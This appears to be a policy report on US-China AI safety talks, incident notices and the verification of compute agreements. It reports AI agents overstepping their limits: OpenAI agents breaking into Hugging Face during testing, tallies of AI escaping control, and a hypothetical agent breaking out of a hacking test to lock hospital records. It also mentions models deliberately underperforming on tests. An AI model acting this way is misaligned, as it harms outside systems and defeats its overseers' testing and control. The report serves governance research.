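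The proposals agree that technical experts should attend talks, but for different reasons. MacCarthy and Schonander say the 2024 Geneva talks drifted into politics because American technical experts faced Chinese diplomats. Asia Society thinks the American side lacked technical expertise too, and adds that the two countries' AI safety bodies are poorly matched. CAISI is a US government agency, whereas its closest Chinese equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network that does no testing itself, although several of its member institutions do. Setting up better-matched bodies would require little trust between the two countries.

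Chinese scholars propose more political measures in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), written for a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Xiao wants better communication about major incidents, joint discussion of safety tests, and confidence-building measures for military AI. Sun would extend the promise of human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems and ask Britain, France and Russia to make the promise too. Britain and France already made it for nuclear weapons in 2022, so Russia would be the important addition.

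Xiao also asks Washington to stop viewing all AI governance as a way to contain China, and doubts that safety cooperation can survive politically if each side treats every advance in AI as the other's loss. The American proposals assume that the two governments can separate safety from the rest of their rivalry, and Sheehan would walk away if Chinese officials merely offered safety measures in exchange for chips. The dialogue survived the November chip rule, which is some evidence for the American view, though not strong evidence.

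A related dispute concerns access to models. According to Asia Society, Chinese researchers have argued that they cannot properly assess a system's safety without using it, and people in Washington can easily take this as pressure to hand over American technology. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the company's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model.

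Before the September summit, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, made the more ambitious proposal that the two governments begin discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development. This requires much more trust than the other proposals because of the trust dilemma. China also seems reluctant. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reports a Chinese concern that others could use a slowdown to hold back Chinese AI.

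Talks might also give one government a false sense of security. It could put off its own precautions, or watch its rival's labs less closely, because the rival's officials sounded responsible. The risk is small if each country acts for its own reasons, as in Sheehan's proposal, but considerable if they agree to slow down and neither can check that the other has. Refusing to talk is also risky. Sheehan expects leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions to assume that it is taking none, which gives them another reason to race.

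### What research and unofficial talks have produced

American and Chinese researchers cooperate far more than their governments do, and they work together more than researchers from any other two countries. Bucknall and colleagues found that in AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and has stayed ahead since. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-author, and the number of papers doesn't measure how much they improved safety.

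Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of working together. In 2015 a team there invented deep residual networks, which greatly advanced AI everywhere. But such American ventures also considerably helped China's technology industry, and the laboratory's first head later founded 01.AI, a Chinese AI company.

Track 2 dialogues are talks between experts who do not formally represent their governments. Tsinghua's centre and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security since October 2019, and have published research reports and three reports on AI terminology. In another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, senior Chinese computer scientists such as Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin signed statements on red lines alongside Western colleagues. Kelly's *Ahead of Beijing* describes talks on loss of control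 that the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, held in Shanghai and Beijing before the May 2026 summit.

These dialogues have produced definitions, joint statements and personal contacts. It is much harder to show that they have changed how a lab builds its models or what a government has promised. Most accounts of their value come from participants, who have reason to think well of them. Asia Society says that American officials, including CAISI's staff, have not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers, even at conferences both attended.

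The terminology reports may be the most practical result, because two governments cannot reliably warn each other of an AI "incident" until they agree on what the word means.

### Designing an incident notice

Before the incident channel can work, the two governments have to decide what triggers a notice, how a company's report reaches its government, what the notice contains, who receives it and what happens next.

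In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo suggests that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely trigger for using the channel. Kyle Chan expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. According to Tom's Hardware, the system proposed before the summit could cover rogue AI anywhere in the world and any act by one country's autonomous system that the other might mistake for an attack.

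Triolo's trigger would give earlier warning than Chan's but would produce many more notices. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网, reports that Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted 306 cases of AI escaping human control in July 2026, or about ten a day. Most of these cases must have been minor, and officials notified of each one would soon stop reading the notices.

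*US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) compares AI risk to disease, and the World Health Organization's rules for outbreaks suggest a way to set the threshold for reporting AI incidents. Health officials ask four questions, including whether an outbreak is serious, whether it is unusual and whether it might spread abroad. If the answer to any two is yes, they must report it within 24 hours. For AI, the questions could be whether an agent is still active, whether it has entered systems abroad, whether it has done serious harm, and whether the other country might take it for an attack. Fixed questions would also leave less room for argument about what counts as a serious threat to national security. 虎嗅网 says the two governments have not settled who decides what counts as such a threat, and that Beijing insists on reciprocity.

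Triolo points out that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. A government cannot warn its rival about something that its own companies have not yet reported. Existing reporting deadlines differ greatly. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to a state office. China requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, though its rule was not written for AI.

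The first notice should go out before anyone is sure of the cause, which can take days to establish, as it did after the Hugging Face attack. It could be short:

- when and where the behaviour began, and which systems it has affected
- whether it is still going on
- whether the sender's government ordered it
- technical details that help defenders to block the agent, such as the internet addresses it uses
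- the name of a specialist to call

The sender could leave out the model's weights, its test results and the methods investigators used to find the agent. An unrepaired software flaw is harder to handle, because describing it could help the rival's hackers exploit it, but silence could leave hospitals exposed. One compromise is to send the addresses immediately and describe the flaw when a repair is ready.

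Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution adds that both leaders should be told quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Staff who receive a notice would confirm it, warn the operators of affected systems and report back what they find. The sender would stop the agent and send updates. Neither country should have to suspend its defences because of a notice.

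Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking. Monthly test messages would be an easy way to start, and would show whether anyone answers at night.

### An accident at a hospital

Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks out of a hacking test and locks the patient records of a hospital in Chengdu, forcing doctors to postpone operations and ambulances to go elsewhere. This would call for a notice under any of the proposed triggers. But the hospital would probably discover the problem before the company did, so the first message might be Beijing asking whether the agent was American. The channel should therefore carry questions as well as warnings, and Washington should be able to reply that it does not know yet.

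A notice would calm the situation only if Chinese officials believed it. Suppose they initially see a 30% chance that the US government ordered the attack. They think an innocent government would send a notice 90% of the time, while a guilty one would pretend it was an accident half the time. After receiving the notice, they should put the chance of an ordered attack at:

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 19%

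Suppose the notice also includes the agent's addresses and a way to unlock the records. A guilty government would rarely share these, because that would end its attack. If it would share them only 10% of the time, and an innocent government still 90% of the time, the estimated chance of guilt falls below 5%. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is a strong argument against removing everything sensitive from a notice, because the details that help the hospital recover also make the explanation believable.

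### A suspected attack

Suppose instead that an AI agent cuts the power to a port near Los Angeles while the Chinese navy is exercising around Taiwan. American investigators find that the agent runs on a Chinese open-weight model. Anyone can download such a model, so its origin is weak evidence of who is responsible. Washington asks Beijing through the channel, and Beijing denies any involvement.

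The denial should hardly change anyone's mind, because a guilty government would deny it too. Practical help would be better evidence. Beijing could shut down servers that the agent was using in China, for example, or identify the people who had rented them. Even that would not be conclusive, since a government might sacrifice a few servers to hide its role.

Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Technical staff can deal with most of an accident. If officials suspect an attack, leaders and military commanders have to decide how to respond, and technical staff can help mainly by getting them reliable facts quickly. Xiao warns that malfunctions may become harder to tell from deliberate attacks as AI systems grow more autonomous. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise suggested that a delay of even a few hours could matter.

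A reported near miss from the spring of 2026 would not have met any of these triggers in time. According to 虎嗅网's summary of a CNN report, an American military analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. If the account is accurate, no AI had escaped control, and the Americans involved did not know until the last moment that they had anything to report. An incident channel could have helped only if the troops had boarded, by giving Washington a quick way to explain its mistake.

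## Whether an agreement could be verified

A promise to hold back is worth much less without verification, whereas an incident notice can be useful even to a government that doubts it. The United States and China can probably already find most of each other's large data centres, but they cannot see what the computers inside are doing, and nobody has yet built most of the tools needed to find out.

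### Shavit's scheme

Many current proposals build on a plan from 2023. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out how a government could check that nobody had used a large number of AI chips for a forbidden training run. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.) It would require changes on the chip, in the data centre and in the supply chain:

- At random moments, each chip saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The fingerprint is a short string computed from the weights. It doesn't reveal them, but different weights would give a different string.
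- The developer keeps a transcript of every large training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors test whether the transcript would really have produced the weights behind a fingerprint. If it would, it also tells them how much compute the run took and what data it used.
- Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that they know how many each owner has and can inspect a random sample.

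Shavit presented this as a design with several unsolved problems. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, that is hard to distinguish from training, so some chips would have to be exempt. Owners had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Nvidia once used similar firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards, but miners found ways round it, and a government would have far more resources than they did.

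*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight later proposals and divides verification into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing chips that someone has hidden, and checking what known chips do. The proposals contribute most to checking known chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden chips are the most likely cause of failure, because inspectors who cannot find them see only what a state chooses to show.

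### Which tools exist

| Means | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| **Declarations** | Numbers of chips, sites and planned training runs | Used in arms control; only proposed for AI |
| **Satellite images** | Large data centres | In use |
| **Power records** | Sites with a large, constant load | Records exist, but a rival needs the host country's help to see them |
| **Chip tracking** | Who owns new chips | Partly in use, through export licences and sales records |
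| **On-site inspections** | Chips, cables and signs of tampering | Used in arms control; only proposed for AI |
| **Whistleblowers and interviews** | Hidden sites and false declarations | Used in other fields; could start soon |
| **National intelligence** | Potentially any of these | In use |
| **Security features in chips** | Which code and model a chip ran | Some features in use; not proven against a determined state |
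| **Devices on network cables** | Data passing between chips or leaving a site | Proposed, with some early technical work |
| **Sensors beside chips** | Whether declared work accounts for all of the chips' activity | Proposed |
| **Zero-knowledge proofs** | That a claim is true, without the data behind it | Tried in experiments; far too slow for large models |
| **A neutral data centre** | Whether a secret model meets agreed rules | Proposed |

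Existing tools are mostly good at finding things. Export controls may soon add some information about chips. UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers* reported that the American rule on rented chips, which officials were still preparing, would require exporters and data-centre operators to check who owns and controls their customers. These checks would help Washington but give Beijing no information about American chips.

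Tracking new chips is feasible because production depends on TSMC and, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, on just three makers of high-bandwidth memory. The United States could therefore learn much from friendly countries, but it would need China's permission to count the chips Huawei makes. In November 2026 nine countries joined the United States in a declaration that included a promise of joint action against AI smuggling, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Neither Taiwan, home of TSMC, nor the Netherlands, home of ASML, was among the nine, and China objected to the arrangement as an exclusive bloc.

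Verification through whistleblowers requires no new technology, but its value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is then 92% if 500 people know and 22% if 50 do. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for about 15 years despite its huge staff, so the real chances in a closed state may be far lower.

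### Checking a computer that belongs to a rival

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, is the fullest study of how rival states could check each other's computing. It concludes that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort.

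Security features inside chips offer the clearest evidence of what a chip has done. Some of Nvidia's chips already support confidential computing, which hides data from the machine's operator during processing and can prove which code ran. But Harack and colleagues warn that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about an alleged backdoor, and the US government would be unlikely to trust Huawei's account of what is in its chips. Any new feature would also take years to reach a large share of the chips in use.

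Harack and colleagues see more promise in separate devices, such as ones placed on the network cables between chips. These can be simple enough for older factories to make while both countries watch. The researchers think engineers might design, build and install them in as little as several months of focused work.

That looks like a best case. The same report says many questions remain about the cost and difficulty of using such devices on a large scale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, is also more cautious. It says some devices could be added to existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware, and states could probably get round all of these technical methods until research has gone much further. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly calls the methods feasible in principle but "unevenly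 mature in practice". The Oxford and RAND reports agree that states could eventually make verification work, but the two are not fully independent because they share an author, Miles Brundage.

Some newer research tries to narrow the task. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a whole cluster and the outside world, so that inspectors do not have to trust every chip. The method works only for clusters that inspectors know about, and the paper leaves it to others to determine whether the declared work is allowed.

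Once inspectors have reliable fingerprints of what a data centre processed, they still have to examine the data without learning a rival's secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that both countries build and guard:

1. The developer's data centre produces fingerprints of its models, code and data as it works.
2. Later, the developer sends the actual files to the neutral centre in encrypted form.
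3. The centre confirms that the files match the fingerprints, so the developer cannot substitute harmless ones.
4. It runs tests that both countries have supplied, without showing either country the other's data.
5. It reports only whether the developer kept to the rules.

Such a narrow report would ease the conflict between openness and security that has blocked many arms treaties. It would also keep either country from learning exactly how close its rival is, since that knowledge can make a race more dangerous.

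Human experts might need to examine cases that the automatic tests cannot settle. Their memories cannot be wiped afterwards as a computer's can, so Harack and colleagues discuss limiting each expert to a yes or no, perhaps signalled with a flag visible from outside the building. In extreme cases, the experts might have to live in isolation for years. Microsoft and Huawei have set a milder precedent by letting governments examine their source code at tightly controlled sites.

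Engineers from both countries would have to trust the equipment, but so far Western researchers have written most of the proposals. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a November paper with Chinese, American and European authors, is an exception. It examines what the two countries could verify together and what the limits are.

### How visible is a large training run?

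Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of 5 × 10^26 operations or more, about seven or eight times Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute. Assuming a chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day, a run of that size would take about 14.5 million chip-days, or about 145,000 chips for 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, the chips would draw about 200 megawatts (MW).

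According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW, which is enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Those sites need cooling towers or large chiller plants that look out of place on a building of their size. At about 1 MW, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container.

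The 10 MW figure comes from a single study. Its classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed every one below it, but the sample included only four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better than the classifier, but the study did not test it against a state trying to hide its data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Power records are not conclusive either, because cryptocurrency mines also draw a large, constant load. American officials have identified 137 such mines in the United States, some using up to 500 MW.

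The larger problem is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. The table is based on the assumption that this amount falls by two-thirds each year, while the chips and the 100-day limit stay the same.

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same result | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 5 × 10^26 | 145,000 | 200 MW |
| **1** | 1.7 × 10^26 | 48,000 | 68 MW |
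| **2** | 5.6 × 10^25 | 16,000 | 23 MW |
| **3** | 1.9 × 10^25 | 5,400 | 7.5 MW |
| **4** | 6.2 × 10^24 | 1,800 | 2.5 MW |

After about two years and nine months, the site becomes too small for satellites to detect reliably. The rate of progress is uncertain, but somewhat slower progress would not delay this by much. If the compute needed halves every eight months, as the researchers cited by the IEA estimate, the same result after three years takes about 6,400 chips and 9 MW. A developer that could wait 300 days instead of 100 would need only a third as many chips in any year.

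An agreement could lower its limit each year to keep up, but it would then cover more ordinary commercial models. In the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, outright bans begin at anything from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. On the assumptions above, the higher limit corresponds to about 290,000 chips and 400 MW, and the lower one to 290 chips and 0.4 MW, which is too little for satellites to detect. The proposal with the lowest limit therefore depends on registering chips and monitoring any group of them with more computing power than 16 H100s.

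Registration would have to include chips that companies already own. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, but might leave around a million unaccounted for. A million chips would be enough for almost seven of the 145,000-chip runs, although one owner is unlikely to have them all.

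Decay matters less if the aim is only to monitor the most advanced models. The largest training runs may keep growing, and Shavit suggests that society most needs time to adapt to the newest models. But an agreement never to build a certain kind of system has to keep preventing it even after it becomes cheaper to build.

### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

Inspectors could check a random sample of registered chips instead of every one. If 1% of a country's chips were used in a forbidden run, the chance that a sample of n chips includes none of them is 0.99^n, which falls below 5% when n reaches 299. Checking 299 chips would therefore find at least one misused chip with 95% probability, whether the country has 100,000 chips or 10 million.

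This assumes that the inspectors have a complete list of chips, choose from it at random, and always recognise a misused chip. If they recognise one only half the time, they need to check 598 chips. If the misused chips are not on the list, the inspectors will not find them by sampling from it.

Inspectors also need larger samples for smaller runs. If 145,000 of the world's 20.2 million chips took part in a run, a sample of 416 chips would be enough. If only 5,400 took part, inspectors would need to sample about 11,200.

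Shavit's own calculation allows for chips that have not saved a fingerprint recently. It assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a forbidden run of about 10^25 operations. To have a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. With 20 million chips, the number of inspectors needed would roughly double.

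The staff would be affordable, but detecting a run 30 days after it ends may be too late, because the developer could already have copied the model. Shavit therefore proposes sampling continuously and looking for runs that have reached only a fraction of the limit.

### Tests and everyday use

A promise to test models before release is hard to verify. A rival needs to know that the developer tested the model it actually released, that the tests were good, and that the model did not deliberately underperform. Fingerprints could establish which model the developer tested, but not whether the tests were good. A developer that has seen the questions can prepare its model for them, but a country that keeps its tests secret cannot easily prove that they measure what it claims. Harack and colleagues suggest publishing the testing equipment and keeping only the questions secret.

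Running a model is harder to check than training it. A frontier training run needs thousands of closely linked chips for weeks and produces a single training history that inspectors can examine. A finished model can do millions of small, unrelated jobs on scattered machines. Shavit notes that people can copy its weights undetectably and run them on consumer graphics cards. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on forbidden development and leaves forbidden use to later work.

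Checking how AI is used would also intrude more on privacy than checking how it is trained, since the records would include customers' conversations and perhaps military plans. Harack and colleagues suggest that a state might accept checks after a delay, when the information was less sensitive. Delayed checks would not help to stop an attack in progress, however. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested when they did so, and a limit on training runs would not by itself have covered the break-in.

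### Could anyone recognise a superintelligence project?

The treaty that Katzke and Futerman propose in *The Manhattan Trap* depends partly on their claim that a superintelligence project would stand out from most civilian AI by its size.

A site's size is a poor guide to its use, because commercial sites are already larger than the 200 MW training run in the example. The smallest of the 21 largest AI sites under construction in the United States is a 600 MW project, so such a run could take up a third of it while the rest served customers. Shavit says there is "no easily-observable difference" between training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse, because both use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Heavy security would not reveal a superintelligence project either, since companies also protect commercial models from theft.

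Inspectors with access to training records could learn much more, such as what the developer had trained the model to do. But they would still have no agreed way to distinguish a commercial model from a step towards superintelligence.

Some of the important work might not happen in a large data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a state could develop forbidden methods on a small secret cluster and then use them in a large run elsewhere. Inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in the runs they monitor, which would at least keep such methods off the biggest machines. They could do nothing about a project that did both its research and its training in secret.

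Katzke and Futerman are right that a superintelligence project would probably need a large, visible site at present. But an outsider who saw the site would not know its purpose, which strengthens the case for limiting all large training runs, whatever they are for.

### How much checking each agreement needs

| Agreement | What each government would need to check | How well it could do so now |
|---|---|---|
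| **Incident channel** | Whether a notice is accurate | Often well enough, using its own records of the incident |
| **Exchange of testing methods** | Whether the methods work | Well, by trying them |
| **Tests before release** | Whether developers honestly tested the models they released | Poorly |
| **Limit on large training runs** | Where all the large clusters are and what they compute | Partly: it can find most large sites but not see the work |
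| **Ban on superintelligence** | The same at ever lower limits, and research as well | Poorly, and worse each year |
| **Human control of weapons** | What the software may do and how commanders use it | Hardly at all |

An incident channel needs little verification because neither side gives anything up by using it. The mechanism was not yet operating by mid-November, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, and communication had depended largely on direct contact between senior officials. The main risk is that a country will not report an incident, and verifying the notices it does send would not reveal this. Harack and colleagues note that the Soviet Union tried to keep the Chernobyl disaster secret. They also consider a much more ambitious arrangement, in which shared systems would detect emergencies inside each country's data centres, and think it might be verifiable after five years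 of work. Under that arrangement, a rival could also misuse a mechanism for shutting down dangerous AI.

Rules on AI weapons are the hardest to verify. An inspector who examined an armed drone closely enough to learn what its software could do would also learn about the rest of the drone. Its owner could change the software the next day, or have a computer elsewhere send the command to fire. Harack and colleagues suggest that weapons could keep sealed logs for a neutral body to read after a conflict, though long missions might produce more data than a weapon could store. Even a perfect log could show only that an officer pressed a button, not whether the officer had thought about it. The researchers rate the prospects for verifying rules on AI weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of effort. The understanding on military decisions that Bessent described is therefore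 mostly a statement of intent.

A limit on training lies between these cases, and governments can prepare for one before they agree to it. Joint research on verification is among the less risky kinds of safety work for rivals to share. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) also notes that many of the same tools would help a government enforce rules on its own companies.

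Even imperfect verification tools could persuade a government to pause. In the worked example of an AI race, C = 3 means that losing control would be three times as bad for a government as a safe win would be good. Such a government should pause only if it thinks there is at least a 67% chance that its rival will pause too. If it initially puts that chance at 50%, and inspections would catch a cheating rival 80% of the time and never accuse an honest one, then a clean inspection raises the chance that the rival is complying to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83%. Inspections that caught only half of all cheating would raise it to 67%, which is just enough. But a government that initially put the chance at 20% would reach only 56%, even with inspections that catch 80% of cheating, and would still race.
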